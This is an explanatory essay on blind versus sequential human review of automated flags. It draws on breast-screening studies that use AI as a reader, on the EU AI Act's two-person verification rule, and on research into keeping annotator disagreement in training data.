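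The difference remains after arbitration. An arbitrator who finds new, independent evidence and confirms the flag raises the probability that the flag is correct from 10% to 31%. The flag would then go forward by a two-to-one majority, even though it is probably wrong. With the grades, the same three votes give a probability of 74% if the first reviewer had strong evidence and 16% if the evidence was weak.

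The arbitrator also needs the reviewers' written reasons, which show what to check. But an arbitrator who reads them first may be swayed by the more persuasive writer, so it is safer to look at the evidence and note a provisional view before reading them.

Arbitration also explains why blinding can either raise or lower the number of people an institution acts on. English centres arbitrate when their two readers disagree. If the second reader copies the first reader's decision to recall a woman, there is no disagreement, and she may be recalled without a panel looking at her mammogram. Cooper and colleagues found a final recall rate of 3.96% with blinding and 4.16% without it. The cancer detection rate was 0.88% with blinding and 0.86% without it. Of the women recalled, 22.1% had cancer in the blinded group and 20.6% in the other.

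In a Dutch study of breast screening, the programme recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed. Blinding the second reader to the first reader's judgement produced more disagreements, which raised the recall rate from 2.9% to 3.3%. It also raised the share of cancers that screening caught from 76% to 83%.

The English differences are small and may not all come from blinding. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded (5.09% compared with 5.35%), even though first readers have no earlier opinion to see. Centres that blind their readers may have more experienced staff or different patients. But the pattern held within six centres that used both methods, which makes differences between centres a less likely explanation.

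### When software disagrees with radiologists

The Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD added software as a third reader, alongside two radiologists, for the mammograms of 55,581 women (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). Each reader worked without access to the others' verdicts. If any of them flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed it using all three verdicts, the software's score and an outline of the area the software had marked.

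Because both radiologists and the software read every mammogram, the researchers could compare combinations of readers. Flags from two radiologists led to recalls for 2.93% of women and found 250 cancers (0.45%). Flags from one radiologist and the software led to recalls for 2.80% and found 261 (0.47%). The second combination sent more cases to the panels (4,972 compared with 4,104), but the panels dismissed enough of the extra flags that fewer women were recalled.

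The software alone flagged about 1,900 women. Panels recalled 87 of them, 19 of whom had cancer. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* summarises a later analysis showing how much the panels' decisions depended on the source of the flag.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Recalled by the panel | Recalled women who had cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Software only | 4.6% | 22% |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
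| Both radiologists but not the software | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| Software and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% |

Panels were three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by only one radiologist as a woman flagged only by the software. Yet cancers were found in about 1% of all the software-only cases and about 0.5% of the single-radiologist cases. This suggests that panels gave the software too little weight, or the radiologists too much. Dembrower and colleagues think that panels tended to dismiss the software's flags because they knew two radiologists had already seen nothing suspicious.

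However, that knowledge is real evidence, and panels were entitled to use it. The researchers also acknowledge that the software may have flagged signs that are harder for a radiologist to see, so mistrust need not be the explanation. Nobody can say how many cancers the panels wrongly dismissed until the researchers follow up the women who were not recalled.

A British study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), had that follow-up, so the researchers knew which of the 45,602 women had later developed cancer. They took old mammograms from two London centres and replaced the second reader's decision with that of Google's software. Then 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrated the cases that each centre's rules sent to arbitration.

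The arbitrators overruled the software on 93 women who did have cancer. Of these cancers, 13 had been found at the original screening, 28 appeared between screening rounds, and 52 were found at the next round, about three years later. The software and the first reader together had flagged 32% of the cancers that later appeared between rounds, but arbitration reduced that share to 9%.

Researchers could compare the software's marks with the cancer's position in 84 of the 93 women. In 36 of them, the software had not marked the cancer correctly, so an arbitrator could rightly find nothing wrong in the marked area and still miss the cancer. The most worrying cases are 24 others in which the software had marked the cancer and nothing else.

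Panels can also have information that the software lacks. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a centre where software sent 1,345 extra cases to senior readers, who recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers. The software had not considered earlier mammograms, which can show that a mark has not changed for years and is therefore much less alarming than a new one. The readers dismissed more than half of the extra cases after looking at these earlier images.

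In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues studied a different arrangement in Germany, in which an alert appears only after the radiologist has judged the mammogram. If the radiologist marks a mammogram as normal but the software rates it highly suspicious, the software shows where the problem might be and prompts the radiologist to reconsider. This is close to linear sequential unmasking, since the radiologist commits to a judgement before seeing the software's.

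Radiologists saw this alert 2,233 times among 260,739 women and accepted it 1,077 times. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, though the second radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it. The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without it.

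Radiologists chose case by case whether to use the software, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Besides the alert, the software also had a second feature, which tagged 59% of the mammograms in the software group as normal before the radiologists read them. They spent a median of 16 seconds on a tagged case, compared with 30 on an unclassified one. They did not judge the tagged cases blind, although they still diagnosed 20 cancers among them.

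The strongest evidence on outcomes comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to screening with software. The software's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram, and the software marked suspicious areas for them. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*, report 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000 women with software and 5.0 without. Recall rates were 2.1% with software and 1.9% without, and the software group needed 44% fewer readings.

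*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. In the two years after screening, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared in the software group and 1.76 in the group without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out a rate more than 20% higher with software, as it was designed to do. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with software and 73.8% without, and it correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

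MASAI tested several changes together, so it can't show whether radiologists would do better or worse if they gave a verdict before seeing the software's marks. It does show that a second human reading of every case is not always necessary for good results.

### The European rule on biometric identification

Under Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act, an organisation may not act on an identification from a remote biometric identification system until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. These systems recognise people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing their faces or other physical traits with a database. The rule doesn't cover checks that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as those at passport gates.

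The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. This exception can cover officials whose mistakes can lead to an arrest or a deportation. The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk requirements, and this one now starts on 2 December 2027.

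Article 14(5) requires both people to confirm an identification, so either can stop it by refusing. This reduces wrong actions only if the second person doesn't copy the first.

The word "separately" suggests independent judgement, but the article doesn't expressly bar the second person from knowing the first person's conclusion. The Act's introductory text says it could be enough for the system to record the two verifications automatically in its logs. A log with two names and two times would show that both people confirmed the match, but not whether either hesitated. National authorities or the courts may interpret the rule more strictly once it applies.

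### Disagreement in training data

Institutions often use reviewers' decisions to train the next version of their software. When several people have judged the same case, developers commonly keep only the majority verdict. This also loses reviewers' doubts, because the software learns only from the majority and flags future cases accordingly.

Suppose three independent reviewers judge each of the 900 flags. They unanimously confirm about 53, of which 88% are right. They confirm another 112 by two votes to one, and only 31% of those are right. Majority labelling records all 165 as "confirmed". A developer who instead kept the votes could give the software a target of 0.88 for the first group and 0.31 for the second.

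More reviewers from the same pool will eventually outvote independent mistakes, but they won't help when only a minority of the pool knows why a flag is wrong. If one reviewer in ten understands a dialect well enough to see that a phrase is harmless, such reviewers will be the majority on less than 3% of random three-person panels. The other 97% of panels can label the phrase as abuse.

In *Dealing with Disagreements* (2022), Aida Mostafazadeh Davani, Mark Díaz and Vinodkumar Prabhakaran trained a model on hate speech and emotion datasets to predict each annotator's label separately, and combined the predictions only at the end. In seven tasks, it did as well as or better than a model trained on majority labels. The spread among its predictions also matched real disagreement between annotators better than standard measures of uncertainty did. An institution could use that spread to choose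 which cases need a second reviewer.

Eve Fleisig, Rediet Abebe and Dan Klein's *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) presents a model that estimates which group a possibly offensive text is about and predicts how members of that group would rate it. This gives extra weight to people who may understand the insult better, though members of a group also disagree with one another.

Some disagreement is just error, and software shouldn't learn to reproduce it. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), Leon Weber-Genzel and colleagues looked for a way to separate errors from real ambiguity. Four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether one followed from the other, and explained each label. They then judged whether their own and one another's explanations made sense. If an annotator no longer stood by an explanation, the label was probably a mistake. Two sound explanations for different labels suggested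 that the pair was ambiguous. Reviewers' reasons are therefore useful for training as well as for arbitration.

Most of this research concerns language, where people can reasonably disagree about what counts as offensive. A face match has a correct answer even if nobody knows it, so the aim there is to preserve uncertainty about that answer. In both cases, developers should prefer verdicts that reviewers gave before seeing the software's output. Otherwise the software is partly trained on its own earlier decisions.

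### Paying for a second look

At 20 minutes a file, a second review of all 900 flags would take 300 hours. If an office acts only on flags that both reviewers confirm, the second reviewer needs to see only the 234 that the first confirmed. This takes 78 hours and leads to the same actions.

But the second reviewer would soon realise that a colleague had confirmed every file in the pile, so the review would no longer be blind. The office could mix in 234 rejected flags, much as Britain's benefits department mixes unflagged control cases into its referrals. This would bring the total to 156 hours, about half the time needed to review everything twice. The office would also learn from the extra files how often reviewers disagree about rejections.

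Using software as the second reader shifts some of the work to arbitration. In the study by Warren and colleagues, it halved the number of ordinary human readings but increased arbitrations by 53%. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* estimates from a simulation that the same software would cut reading time by 32%. When the researchers ran it at 12 sites, they found its threshold needed recalibrating, so somebody also has to keep checking the software.

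Random sampling is cheaper still, and it can measure copying. Suppose the office blinds a random share of its second reviewers. If blind reviewers agree with a share *b* of the first reviewers' confirmations and the others agree with a share *s*, the proportion of would-be disagreements that vanish when reviewers can see the first verdict is

$$\frac{s-b}{1-b}$$

In the example, independent reviewers would agree with 38% of confirmations. If unblinded reviewers agreed with 69%, their disagreement rate would be half that of the independent reviewers. A test with 100 files in each group would be enough to detect a difference that large, and would take about 67 hours.

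A sample can show that a review stage isn't working, but it doesn't protect people whose files weren't sampled. As with written replies to dissents, an office could reserve full blind review for actions that are hard to undo and sample the rest.

Closed cases need sampling too, because nobody is otherwise likely to look at them again. Of the 666 flags that first reviewers reject in the example, 18 are right. A random sample of 100 would contain two or three of these. A blind second reviewer would confirm about two of them, along with about 19 wrong flags, so the office would have to investigate about 21 disagreements to find two real cases. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious a missed case is. A bank might accept missing two small frauds, but a hospital would find it much harder to accept missing two cancers.
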